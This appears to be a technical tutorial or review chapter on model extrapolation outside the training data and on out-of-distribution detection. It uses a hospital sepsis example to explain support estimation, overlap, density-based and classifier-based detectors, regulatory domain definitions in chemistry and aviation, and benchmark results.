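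Assuming smoothness also lets analysts bound the missing rewards instead of predicting them. Khan and colleagues tested this on 16,628 visits to the Yahoo front page, where the site had shown articles at random. They kept only the visits consistent with a rule that showed some users just the more promising half of the articles. From these, they estimated the click rate of rules that restricted fewer users. They could check their estimates because the original data were random.

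The regression model alone overestimated the click rate. With $L = 1$, the smoothness intervals were 74 to 92 per cent narrower than the Manski bounds. Each user characteristic ran from 0 to 1, so even this limit allowed the click rate to go from 0 to 100 per cent across the full range of one characteristic. For larger values of $L$, the intervals consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the random data. The overlap was sometimes small, which Khan and colleagues attribute to errors in estimating the part of the click rate that the records covered.

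Conferences face the same question when they change how they assign papers to reviewers. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) used data from a workshop and from AAAI 2022, an AI conference with 8,450 papers. They found that reviews were better when the assignment gave more weight to the similarity between a submission and the reviewer's own papers. Khan and colleagues cite this work as an application of smoothness and monotonicity bounds.

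### Effects that add up

Structural assumptions can give a single number. Recall the 30-year-old with kidney failure, whose age and kidney function were both in the training data but never together. Suppose the records show these risks:

| Age | Healthy kidneys | Kidney failure |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1% | no patients |
| 40 to 60 | 3% | 9% |

An additive model assumes that the risk is the sum of one term for age and one for the kidneys. Kidney failure raises older patients' risk from 3 to 9 per cent, so under this assumption it also adds 6 percentage points to younger patients' risk, raising it from 1 per cent to 1 + 9 − 3 = 7 per cent. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) generalises this calculation. If an unseen combination is a weighted sum of seen ones, with weights that add up to 1 (here 1, 1 and −1), an additive function's value for it equals the same weighted sum of the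 function's values for the seen combinations.

The hospital needs all three groups. If it had only younger patients with healthy kidneys and older patients with kidney failure, it could not tell how much of the difference came from age.

*First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) proves an extrapolation result for functions of the form $f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, in which each $f_i$ can have any shape. Each feature's distribution must stay roughly the same, but the combinations of features may change much more. The covariance matrix of the features must also be well-conditioned, which rules out features that are almost perfectly correlated. If kidney function declined with age in nearly the same way in every training patient, tiny errors in the data would produce large errors in the estimates of their separate effects.

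Dong and Ma call their assumptions stylised, and the prediction depends heavily on them. For example, many medical models add effects on the log-odds scale rather than on the risk itself. On that scale, kidney failure multiplies the odds of sepsis by about 3.2, and the prediction for the young patient drops from 7 per cent to about 3 per cent. Both models fit the three recorded groups perfectly. With more age groups and more grades of kidney disease, the hospital could check for interactions among the combinations it has seen, but the missing combination could still be an exception.

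Additivity alone doesn't help with the 75-year-old, because the training data has no patients over 60 from whom to estimate the age term. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021), which studies pretrial risk assessment, combines additivity with smoothness. Each term then has its own limits, based on the distance from the training data in that feature alone. For a 75-year-old with kidney failure, the hospital could take the kidney term from younger patients and would need an interval only for the age term.

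### Noise that reaches past the edge

Most regression models add noise to the outcome, as in $Y = g(X) + \varepsilon$. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, consider models that add it to the input instead:

$$Y = g(X + \varepsilon).$$

Suppose the hospital wants to predict how many days a patient will spend in intensive care. Under this model, one could think of $X + \varepsilon$ as a biological age. Some 60-year-olds have the body of a 65-year-old, so we can learn from their stays what $g$ looks like at 65, even though nobody in the data is older than 60.

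This requires $g$ to be monotone, say increasing. The longest stays among 60-year-olds then belong to those with the highest biological ages. If biological age varies around actual age with a standard deviation of 4 years, the stay that only 2.5 per cent of 60-year-olds exceed equals $g$ at about 67.8. A neural network that models the whole distribution of outcomes can learn both $g$ and the size of the noise from the rest of the data. Least-squares regression ignores this information because it fits only the average outcome. Quantile regression fits the upper percentiles but does not link a high percentile at 60 to a typical outcome at 68.

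The method can extrapolate only a limited distance. In a sample of 10,000 patients whose ages are spread evenly over 40 years, about 250 are within a year of 60, and only about six of those are in the top 2.5 per cent. Predicting outcomes at age 75 would require a 60-year-old whose biological age is almost four standard deviations above her actual age, and only about one in 11,000 meets that condition. The method also needs outcomes that vary in degree, so it doesn't work for a yes-or-no label such as sepsis, which has no upper percentiles.

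Shen and Meinshausen prove that engression can extrapolate under assumptions such as monotonicity, which are not enough for least-squares or quantile regression to do so. They report that engression also works on simulated and real data, and that modeling noise in the input suits many real situations.

Developers can partly test whether the noise is in the input or the outcome within the training support. Outcomes should vary more where the curve is steep if the noise is in the input, and equally everywhere if it is in the outcome. But where the curve is straight, the two models can produce identical data, and a long stay at age 60 may then reflect a complication unrelated to ageing.

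### A chain of intermediate groups

The hospital's patients over 60 do not all differ from the training patients to the same degree. Those aged 62 are probably much like those aged 58, so a model could adapt to them first and move on to older patients step by step. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analyse a method of this kind called gradual self-training. The current model labels the unlabelled inputs from the next group, and a new model trains on those labels. In the notation of *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), step $t$ is

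$$h_t = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{x \in S_t} \ell\big(f(x),\, h_{t-1}(x)\big),$$

where $S_t$ contains the inputs of group $t$. The old model always reproduces its own labels perfectly, so the new one can improve on it only if training has some further preference, such as a boundary that runs through a wide gap in the data.

Suppose that at age 60, lactate is evenly spread between 0.5 and 1.5 in patients without sepsis and between 2.5 and 3.5 in patients with it. Both ranges rise by 0.1 for every year of age. The model starts with a threshold of 2.0 and, at each step, moves it to the middle of the gap between the two groups it has just labelled.

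| Size of each step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 years | All labels are correct at every step, and the threshold reaches 4.0 at age 80 |
| 6 years | 10% of patients without sepsis get the wrong label at age 66, 70% at age 72 and all of them at age 78 |
| 20 years | All patients aged 80 get the label "sepsis" at once |

With steps of 4 years, the ranges move by 0.4, which is less than the distance of 0.5 between the threshold and either group. With steps of 6 years, some patients without sepsis cross the threshold. This leaves no gap around the threshold, so it stays at 2.0 while the patients' values continue to rise. A training method that tolerates a few misfits could recover at age 66, when only a tenth of the labels for patients without sepsis are wrong. By age 72 most of these labels are wrong, so the correct ones are now the misfits.

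The hospital can use its unlabelled records to check whether the two groups stay apart and how far they move at each step, but not whether the group with high lactate is still the one with sepsis. The opposite rule from the earlier proof would also produce these records, and gradual self-training excludes it only by assuming that groups keep their labels as they move.

Errors can also build up in methods that take intermediate steps without intermediate data. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) tests a model that learns how the answer changes when a task's parameters shift slightly. To reach distant tasks, the model applies several small shifts in a row, three for one region and four for a more distant one. Its errors grew with distance, but a standard model did far worse because its predictions levelled off at the edge of the training support.

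### Broader training data

Developers often start from a model already trained on a much larger and more varied dataset. This pretraining can help with unfamiliar inputs, but it may do so by enlarging the training support rather than by enabling the model to extrapolate beyond it.

If the larger dataset includes labelled records of 75-year-olds from other hospitals, patients of that age are inside the combined support and overlap holds. The hospital then has to assume that its risk curve is the same as the other hospitals', meaning there is no concept shift between them, but it no longer has to assume a shape for the curve past 60. It can test whether the curves match for patients under 60, where both sources have labels, but not for older patients.

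If the larger dataset includes older patients' records without sepsis labels, those records enlarge only the support of the inputs. A model may learn from them how blood values vary with age, but the proof with two opposite rules still applies. By contrast, a medical article on how sepsis risk changes with age contains information about the missing labels, as a clinician's advice does, and a language model may be able to use it.

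Researchers can find out which of these explains a success by removing the relevant examples and retraining, as Sun and colleagues did with cyclones. Their networks could not extrapolate from weak tropical cyclones to strong ones, but they could use strong storms from other ocean basins, so the relevant support was wider than a single basin.

For most large pretrained models, nobody has run such a test. A hospital that adopts such a model should therefore ask whether its training data included labelled patients over 60, and treat good results on other unfamiliar inputs as weak evidence of how it will perform on those patients.

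## Estimating where the training data end

Developers have to estimate the training support from a finite list of records, and almost every new patient differs from all of them. If the hospital calculates age to the minute, even a 43-year-old arriving today probably has no exact match in the training data.

A useful estimate of the support requires the developer to choose a scale, meaning how much a new patient can differ from a training record while that record still counts as evidence about them. Without a scale, the estimate can only be the training records alone, which excludes every new patient, or all possible inputs, which excludes nobody. If 10,000 patients are spread evenly over a 40-year age range, neighbours in age are about a day and a half apart. A gap of a week between neighbours is then probably chance, and a gap of five years is probably real. The records don't show how wide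 a gap has to be before it matters for sepsis.

### A combination that range checks accept

The simplest method records the lowest and highest training value of each feature and flags any input with a value outside that range. If a new patient comes from the same distribution as the $n$ training patients, each of the $n + 1$ is equally likely to have the highest value of a continuous feature, and likewise the lowest. The new patient therefore falls outside that feature's range with probability $2/(n+1)$. With 10,000 records and 100 features, at most 2 per cent of patients from the training distribution trigger a false alarm. The check catches the 75-year-old, but a single typing error in the training data, such as 150 for 50, would raise the upper limit to 150.

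Range checks also miss unseen combinations, such as the earlier 30-year-old with kidney failure. Suppose the model's second input is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Half of the training patients are 20 to 40 years old, with creatinine between 60 and 100 micromoles per litre. The other half are 40 to 60, with creatinine between 60 and 400. Age and creatinine are evenly spread within each group. If the 30-year-old has a creatinine of 350, she passes both range checks.

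Three other methods look at the features together. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of training records,

$$x = \sum_i a_i x_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i a_i = 1.$$

As *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) explains, software only has to determine whether suitable weights exist, which is a standard linear programming problem. It doesn't have to construct this shape.

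Leverage comes from linear regression, where it measures how much the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients affects the prediction at $x$:

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{n} + (x - \bar{x})^\top \Big[\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})^\top\Big]^{-1} (x - \bar{x}).$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average training record. Leverage grows with distance from $\bar{x}$, but more slowly in directions where the data vary a lot. It averages $(p+1)/n$ over $n$ training records with $p$ features, and a common cut-off is three times that average.

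Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far $x$ is from the closest training record. The table reports this distance in standard deviations of each feature, with a cut-off of 0.2.

| New patient | Range checks | Convex hull | Leverage (cut-off $9/n$) | Nearest neighbour (cut-off 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 30, creatinine 350 | accepts | flags | flags ($11.8/n$) | flags (0.87) |
| Age 30, creatinine 200 | accepts | accepts | accepts ($3.4/n$) | flags (0.87) |
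| Age 65, creatinine 230 | flags | flags | accepts ($6.4/n$) | flags (0.43) |

All three patients are outside the training support. The convex hull still contains the second, who falls in a gap in the data midway between a 20-year-old with a value of 100 and a 40-year-old with a value of 300. Leverage treats the data as one oval cloud, so it does not flag her or the 65-year-old. It also wrongly flags a 41-year-old with a value of 400, who is inside the support.

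Nearest-neighbour distance does best here, but it depends on the units. With creatinine in micromoles per litre, the closest record to the first patient's is that of a 40-year-old with equally poor kidney function. In milligrams per decilitre, 350 becomes about 4 and 100 becomes about 1.1, so the closest record is that of another 30-year-old, with healthy kidneys. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation removes the effect of the units, but this scaling is also a choice, and it doesn't account for which differences matter for sepsis.

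### The one-class support vector machine

Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, fit a boundary around the data directly. They look for a simple region that a new point from the same distribution will miss with at most a chosen probability. The method, now called the one-class support vector machine, solves

$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu n} \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot \phi(x_i) \ge \rho - \xi_i, \;\; \xi_i \ge 0.$$

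The map $\phi$ sends each record to a space in which a flat boundary corresponds to a curved one around the original data. The method pushes this boundary as far from the origin as it can while keeping most records on the far side. A record that ends up on the wrong side has a positive $\xi_i$, which adds to the cost. The solution accepts a new input when

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x) \ge \rho,$$

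where $k$ is a kernel like the one in the Gaussian process. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and none exceeds $1/(\nu n)$.

These two facts explain the parameter $\nu$, which lies between 0 and 1. Every training record outside the boundary has the maximum weight, so at most $\nu n$ records can be outside. The weights must total 1, so at least $\nu n$ records must have some weight. With $\nu$ = 0.05 and 10,000 patient records, at most 500 are outside the boundary and at least 500 determine its position.

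The bound applies to the training patients and, approximately, to new patients from the same source. It gives no information about how many 75-year-olds the boundary will exclude. Because the method may leave out 5 per cent of ordinary patients, who are inside the support, it estimates a region that contains most of the probability rather than the whole support. Such a boundary is still useful, and Fang and colleagues use one to split their data before retraining.

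The kernel's length scale determines how closely the boundary follows the records. The 30-year-old with a value of 350 is 0.87 standard deviations from her nearest neighbours. With a length scale of 0.2, a record at that distance contributes less than a ten-thousandth as much to her score as an identical patient would. With a length scale of 2, it contributes 91 per cent as much, so she is hard to distinguish from the training patients. Setting the parameter $\nu$ does not show which length scale to use, because $\nu$ limits false alarms with either one.

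### Why the convex hull fails for images

The convex hull is too large with two features, because it fills in gaps, but becomes far too small with many. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) tested how many images from a standard test set fall inside the hull of the corresponding training set. The first test used raw pixels and varied how many were included. The share of images inside the hull fell exponentially with the number of pixel values and was negligible long before the full image was included.

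The researchers repeated the test on a network's internal features, since these might be better organised. They used ResNet-18, an image network trained on the large photo collection ImageNet. It turns each image into 512 numbers, of which they picked 10, 20 or 30 at random.

| Dataset | Training images | Test images inside the hull, 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
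| MNIST | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With other ways of computing the features, the share at 30 features was at most 22 per cent. *Over-parameterization* (2022) similarly reports that image classification requires significant extrapolation in a 64-dimensional feature space.

In high dimensions, new records tend to fall outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of training records. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that the volume of a high-dimensional object is concentrated near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, 63 per cent of the volume is in the outermost 1 per cent of the radius. Averages of training records lie closer to the centre. If 100 features are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a typical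 record is 10 units from the centre, but the average of two records is only about 7. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly in a $d$-dimensional ball, the hull contains a new point with high probability only if the sample exceeds roughly $2^{d/2}/d$, which is about 11 trillion records for $d$ = 100.

New images can fall outside the convex hull of the training data even if images vary in only a few essential ways. In one simulation, all data lay on a one-dimensional curve that bent through many dimensions, and new points still fell outside the hull. How likely a new point is to fall inside depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* notes that when there are more features than records, the hull lies within a flat subspace that a new point will almost never hit.

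Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models extrapolate nearly all the time, meaning that their inputs fall outside the convex hull of the training data. Because these models outperform humans on some tasks, they also conclude that being outside the hull does not indicate how well a model generalises. Test images come from the same source as the training images, so they are inside the training support even when they are outside the hull. The hull therefore cannot define the support, and a check that flags nearly all test images cannot pick out inputs from a different source. A developer could instead measure an input's distance from the hull, and *Over-parameterization* does describe the extrapolation as limited, but this again requires a scale.

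When there are many features, distance can miss an input that is unusual in only one of them. Suppose a hospital record contains age and 99 other features, all independent and roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between two ordinary patients is then about 14.1, give or take 1. For a 75-year-old who is ordinary in every other respect, the typical distance to a training patient is about 14.4. Variation in the other features hides the difference in age, which a range check would have caught.

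### Overlap with many features

Adding features also makes overlap itself less plausible, however well the developer estimates the support. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, derive how restrictive the condition becomes. They compare patients who did and did not receive a treatment, but the mathematics applies equally to training and deployment. Pool the two populations in equal numbers, and let $e(x)$ be the probability that a patient with features $x$ comes from deployment. Strict overlap requires

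$$\eta \le e(x) \le 1 - \eta$$

for some fixed $\eta$ above zero. This is stronger than ordinary overlap, which allows density ratios of any finite size. If a feature is normally distributed in both populations with slightly different means, ordinary overlap holds but strict overlap fails, because the ratio grows without limit in one tail.

Strict overlap looks like a condition on individual patients, but it limits how much the two populations can differ as a whole. For $p$ features with means $\mu^{(j)}$,

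$$\frac{1}{p} \sum_{j=1}^{p} \big| \mu_{tr}^{(j)} - \mu_{de}^{(j)} \big| \le \sqrt{\frac{C\,\Lambda}{p}},$$

where $C$ depends only on $\eta$ and $\Lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, a measure of how strongly they vary together. With $\eta$ = 0.05, $C$ is about 17. For independent features with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference in means can be at most 1.3 with 10 features, 0.41 with 100 and 0.04 with 10,000. If 100 such lab values differ by half a standard deviation on average between the hospital's old and new patients, strict overlap at this level is impossible. The hospital only needs the upper limit on $e(x)$, which caps the density ratio at 19, but dropping the lower limit only raises $C$ to 18.

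The same work shows that under strict overlap, no classifier can tell the two populations apart with an accuracy above $1 - \eta$. Developers can use this bound to test for strict overlap. If a classifier reaches 99 per cent accuracy on held-out records, which it cannot have memorised, strict overlap with $\eta = 0.05$ is very doubtful.

D'Amour and colleagues describe two exceptions. When a few underlying factors drive most of the features, $\Lambda$ grows along with $p$ and the limit stays loose. If the two populations differ only through a summary of the features, such as age alone, overlap in that summary is enough. Otherwise developers face a trade-off, which the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also describes for treatment studies. Including more features makes it more plausible that nothing relevant is missing but makes overlap less plausible. The developers who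 considered dropping sex from the heart-failure data faced the same trade-off.

### High likelihood for the wrong images

A density model seems to avoid these geometric problems. It estimates $p_{tr}(x)$, and the developer refuses to predict wherever the estimate is low. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this idea with Glow, a network that computes an exact density for every image. They reported the result in bits per dimension, the negative logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

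| Training data | Ordinary test images | Images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

Both models gave higher likelihood to images of a kind they had never seen than to images like their training data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an average difference of 1.07 bits per value makes the density of a typical house-number image about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so outliers did not cause the difference. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

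Nalisnick and colleagues trace the gap, in models simple enough to analyse, to the location and spread of the two datasets and the curvature of the learned density. This is less strange given that, in high dimensions, the region where almost all records occur, called the typical set, can exclude the point of highest density. With 100 independent standard normal features, for example, the density at the centre is $e^{50}$ times its typical value, but almost every record is about 10 units away. If the features were medical test results, a patient with exactly average values on all 100 tests would have the highest possible density but would be extremely rare.

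This suggests flagging inputs with unusually high log-density as well as those with unusually low log-density. Such a typicality test could catch many of the house numbers, but it would still miss a foreign image with ordinary density.

### Densities change with the encoding

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the trouble would remain even if the model had learned the true density exactly. Density is probability per unit of input, so it changes when the units are stretched. For an invertible re-encoding $z = f(x)$ of a single feature,

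$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Suppose a blood marker $x$ has density $e^{-x}$ for positive values. The density is 0.99 at one patient's value of 0.01 and 0.05 at another's value of 3, so the first patient looks about 20 times as typical as the second. If the laboratory instead reports the logarithm of $x$, which carries the same information, the density becomes $x e^{-x}$. The densities for the two patients are then 0.01 and 0.15, and the second looks about 15 times as typical as the first.

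Le Lan and Dinh prove that if a density is positive throughout a convex space, then under mild conditions some re-encoding gives each input whatever density one chooses. One such re-encoding makes the density uniform, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can flag any input. With two or more features, a re-encoding can also swap the densities of a normal input and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They argue that a sound detector, given unlimited data, should classify each input the same way under every invertible encoding.

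This objection mostly doesn't apply to the training support itself. An input with zero density keeps zero density under any smooth invertible re-encoding, so a 75-year-old stays outside the support whether the hospital records her age in years or as a logarithm. But deep density models give every input some positive density, so developers have to pick a threshold, and the density ranking matters again. Le Lan and Dinh also doubt that real image datasets have disjoint supports, since even slight normally distributed noise would make every image possible under both. They cite a concurrent analysis that assumes disjoint supports and attributes the failures to the models' estimation errors.

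The remedy they favour divides the density by that of a background distribution, which represents where anomalies come from:

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{tr}(x)}{p_{bg}(x)}.$$

Re-encoding the inputs changes the training and background densities by the same factor, so their ratio $r$ stays the same. Researchers have used a noisier version of the training data, a broader dataset that contains it, and the distribution implied by an image-compression program as the background. The developer still has to guess what the anomalies look like when choosing a background. Using a plain density threshold amounts to guessing that they are spread evenly over the chosen encoding. A hospital with unlabelled deployment records can use those as the background, which makes $r$ the inverse of the density ratio $w$ used for reweighting. Other detectors use the trained classifier's scores instead of modelling the inputs.

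### Ranges declared in advance

Some fields require developers to state where a model applies before anyone uses it. Chemists use quantitative structure–activity relationship models, or QSARs, to predict properties such as toxicity from a molecule's structure. In 2004, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted five principles for validating QSARs for regulatory use. The third is that a model should have "a defined domain of applicability". Training slides from CADASTER, a European project on chemical safety, define this domain as all molecules whose distance to the model is below a threshold. The slides list several such distances, including leverage, the distance to the centre of the training data, and disagreement among several models.

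A valid model can still give an unacceptable prediction for a particular substance. OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds a separate checklist for individual predictions. Assessors check whether the input is correct, whether the substance is within the model's domain, how reliable the prediction is and whether it suits the regulatory purpose. They rate the uncertainty of each item as low, medium or high, weight the items and decide whether the prediction is acceptable. The current second edition (2024) adds a format for reporting results that combine several predictions. In an example from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), one of two predictions is unreliable and outside the domain, so only the other one counts.

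Aviation uses the term operational design domain for the conditions under which a machine-learning component is meant to work. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) offer what they call a first rigorous characterisation of such domains in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. The main European guidance is a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and Issue 02 dates from March 2024. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 for comment, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate without a person present. EASA still described this issue as proposed in September.

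In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain", including in abnormal and edge-case conditions. EASA says authorities should ask developers where the domain's boundaries are, what the system should not be used for, and how they detect and manage drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. It prescribes no single response for when a system leaves that domain. It treats alerts, override and recovery as parts of the human role, which has to be realistic in abnormal operations too. Defining the domain is apparently still difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, reports that developers get no further guidance on how to do it and proposes a framework of its own.

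The hospital could likewise declare a domain of ages 20 to 60, with creatinine up to 100 before age 40 and up to 400 after. Software would check each record against this rule before the model runs and send patients outside the domain to a clinician. The rule catches both 30-year-olds and the 65-year-old. It needs no distance or kernel because it relies on what the developers know about how they collected the data, but it misses differences in features that nobody listed.

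## Detecting single inputs from a classifier's own outputs and features

Developers can declare a range for age or creatinine, but not for the contents of a photograph or an X-ray. Many OOD detectors for images instead use a trained classifier's logits, which are the scores it gives each class before the softmax, or its features, which are usually the values in the layer just before the logits. A detector reduces these to one score per input and flags the input if the score is below a threshold. In what follows, ordinary inputs come from the training distribution, foreign inputs come from elsewhere, and a higher score means an input looks more ordinary.

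### Four scores

The standard baseline, maximum softmax probability, is the classifier's confidence in its own prediction. The energy score adds up the exponentials of the logits without first turning them into shares. For logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$,

$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}, \qquad s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \ln \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}.$$

The first score depends only on the gaps between the logits, while the second also depends on how high they are. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs gives two images these logits:

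| Image | Logits (cat, dog) | Maximum softmax | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat next to a dog | 10, 8 | 88% | 10.13 |
| An airplane | 3, 0 | 95% | 3.05 |

The airplane looks more ordinary by maximum softmax because the gap between its two logits is larger. The energy score ranks the two images correctly, but only because both of the airplane's logits are low in this invented example. Neither score would catch the clerk's typing error from earlier. The sepsis network has a confidence of 99 per cent and an energy score of 1.51 for a recorded age of 150, compared with 92 per cent and −0.48 for a genuine 60-year-old.

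The Mahalanobis score uses features $\phi(x)$ instead of logits:

1. Run the training inputs through the classifier and store their features.
2. Compute the mean $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes.
3. Score a new input by its distance to the closest class mean:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance matrix gives less weight to directions in which ordinary inputs vary a lot. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 5 and 0.5, a shift of 2 units in the first adds 0.16 to the squared distance, while the same shift in the second adds 16.

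The nearest-neighbour score is the negative distance from $\phi(x)$ to the $k$-th closest of the stored training features, so it requires no means or covariances. It applies the earlier nearest-neighbour check to features instead of raw inputs. The developer doesn't have to choose units for age or creatinine, because training has already scaled the features in a way that helps to separate the classes.

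### Metrics and rare inputs

Developers can set the threshold with calibration data, which are ordinary inputs held back from training. With 1,000 of these inputs, a threshold just above the 50th-lowest score accepts 95 per cent of them. They need no foreign inputs for this step, but they do need some to measure how well the detector works.

The most common metric is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random ordinary input scores higher than a random foreign one, so random guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100 per cent. If three ordinary inputs score 9, 8 and 6 and two foreign ones score 7 and 3, the ordinary input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83 per cent.

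The false-positive rate at 95 per cent acceptance is the share of foreign inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95 per cent of ordinary ones. Here, "positive" means "accepted as ordinary". *OpenOOD v1.5* treats foreign inputs as the positive class, so its metric of almost the same name is the share of ordinary inputs flagged by a detector that flags 95 per cent of foreign ones. The two rates can differ a lot. If ordinary scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and foreign scores with mean −3 and standard deviation 2, the first rate is 25 per cent and the second is 61 per cent, although the AUROC is 91 per cent under both conventions.

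None of these metrics depends on how common foreign inputs are, but the value of an alarm does. Take a detector that accepts 95 per cent of ordinary inputs and misses half of the foreign ones, and give it 100,000 inputs:

| | 100 foreign inputs | 50,000 foreign inputs |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 4,995 | 2,500 |
| Correct alarms | 50 | 25,000 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 1% | 91% |

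When foreign inputs are rare, only 50 of the detector's 5,045 alarms are correct. A stricter threshold doesn't solve this. To reduce the false alarms to 50, it must accept 99.95 per cent of ordinary inputs, and if the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, it catches only about 5 of the 100 foreign inputs. Whether 100 reviews per correct alarm is too many depends on how much work a review takes and how much harm a missed input does. In the sepsis example, where half of the deployed patients are over 60, the same detector would be quite useful.

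*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested 14 image classifiers with four scores based on logits, including maximum softmax and energy. With thresholds set to accept 95 per cent of in-distribution images, the scores also accepted over 60 per cent of foreign images on average. Assuming that a detector misses half of the foreign inputs is therefore not especially pessimistic.

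### Training with sample outliers

Developers who can change the classifier may train it to be unsure about foreign inputs. In outlier exposure, they add a collection of sample outliers to the training data and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is cross-entropy, $u$ gives every class the same probability and $\alpha$ sets how much the outliers count. With ten classes, a 99 per cent confident prediction on an outlier costs 6.1, while an even spread costs 2.3, the minimum. Another version gives the outliers a class of their own.

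Both versions assume that future foreign inputs will differ from ordinary ones in much the same way as the sample outliers do. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a classifier of keyboards and porcupines with an extra class trained on cups and skyscrapers. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In another experiment, outlier exposure helped a CIFAR-10 classifier on most new-class benchmarks but not on handwritten digits. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy on shifted images of known classes by over 10 per cent.

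Results for these methods are meaningful only if the sample outliers and the test outliers share no classes. The two overlapped in the first version of OpenOOD, and *OpenOOD v1.5* acknowledges that this overlap turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

If the hospital used children's records as outliers, its model might learn to flag patients under 20, but not necessarily a 75-year-old. The hospital's unlabelled records of patients over 60 would be ideal outliers, but if it knew to use them, it would already know that age is the problem and could check each patient's age instead.

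### Results for new classes and for shifted inputs

*OpenOOD v1.5* compares how well nearly 40 methods detect new classes on ImageNet and finds that none is best on every dataset. It reports separate results for near-OOD datasets, which are harder, and far-OOD datasets. In the original *OpenOOD* (2022), the near datasets contain only new classes, while the far ones also look clearly different. A detector may therefore score well on far datasets by picking up the change of style more than the new class. For ImageNet, *OpenOOD v1.5* sorted datasets into near and far by how well detectors did on them, so the gap in scores is partly a result of the grouping.

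Performance also depends on the classifier. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared several methods on OpenOOD's new-class tests. These are some of their AUROCs for ImageNet classifiers:

| Classifier | Energy | SCALE | Ranked activation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84% | 90% | 87% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77% | 59% | 84% |
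| ConvNeXt-B | 59% | 65% | 85% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72% | 69% | 81% |

SCALE multiplies an input's features by a factor that should be larger for ordinary inputs. It computes the factor from the sum of all features divided by the sum of the largest ones. In ResNet-50, a ReLU prevents negative features, so this ratio is at least 1. Many newer networks allow negative features, which can make the total tiny or negative, and SCALE then fails. Guglielmo and Masana's method sorts an input's features by size and replaces each with the average training value at that rank before computing a score. Its performance varied much less between architectures, though it was not the best on ResNet-50. A detector chosen on one network may therefore not work on another.

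Detection gets worse when the ordinary inputs are also shifted. *OpenOOD v1.5* reports that all current approaches struggle once its ordinary test set includes shifted images of known classes. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same distortions, such as noise, blur and bad weather, to both ordinary and new-class images. On ImageNet, detectors that rely on training statistics, such as the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, fell to an AUROC of about 50 per cent. If every image is foggy, ordinary images also lie far from the stored features, so distance no longer separates the two groups.

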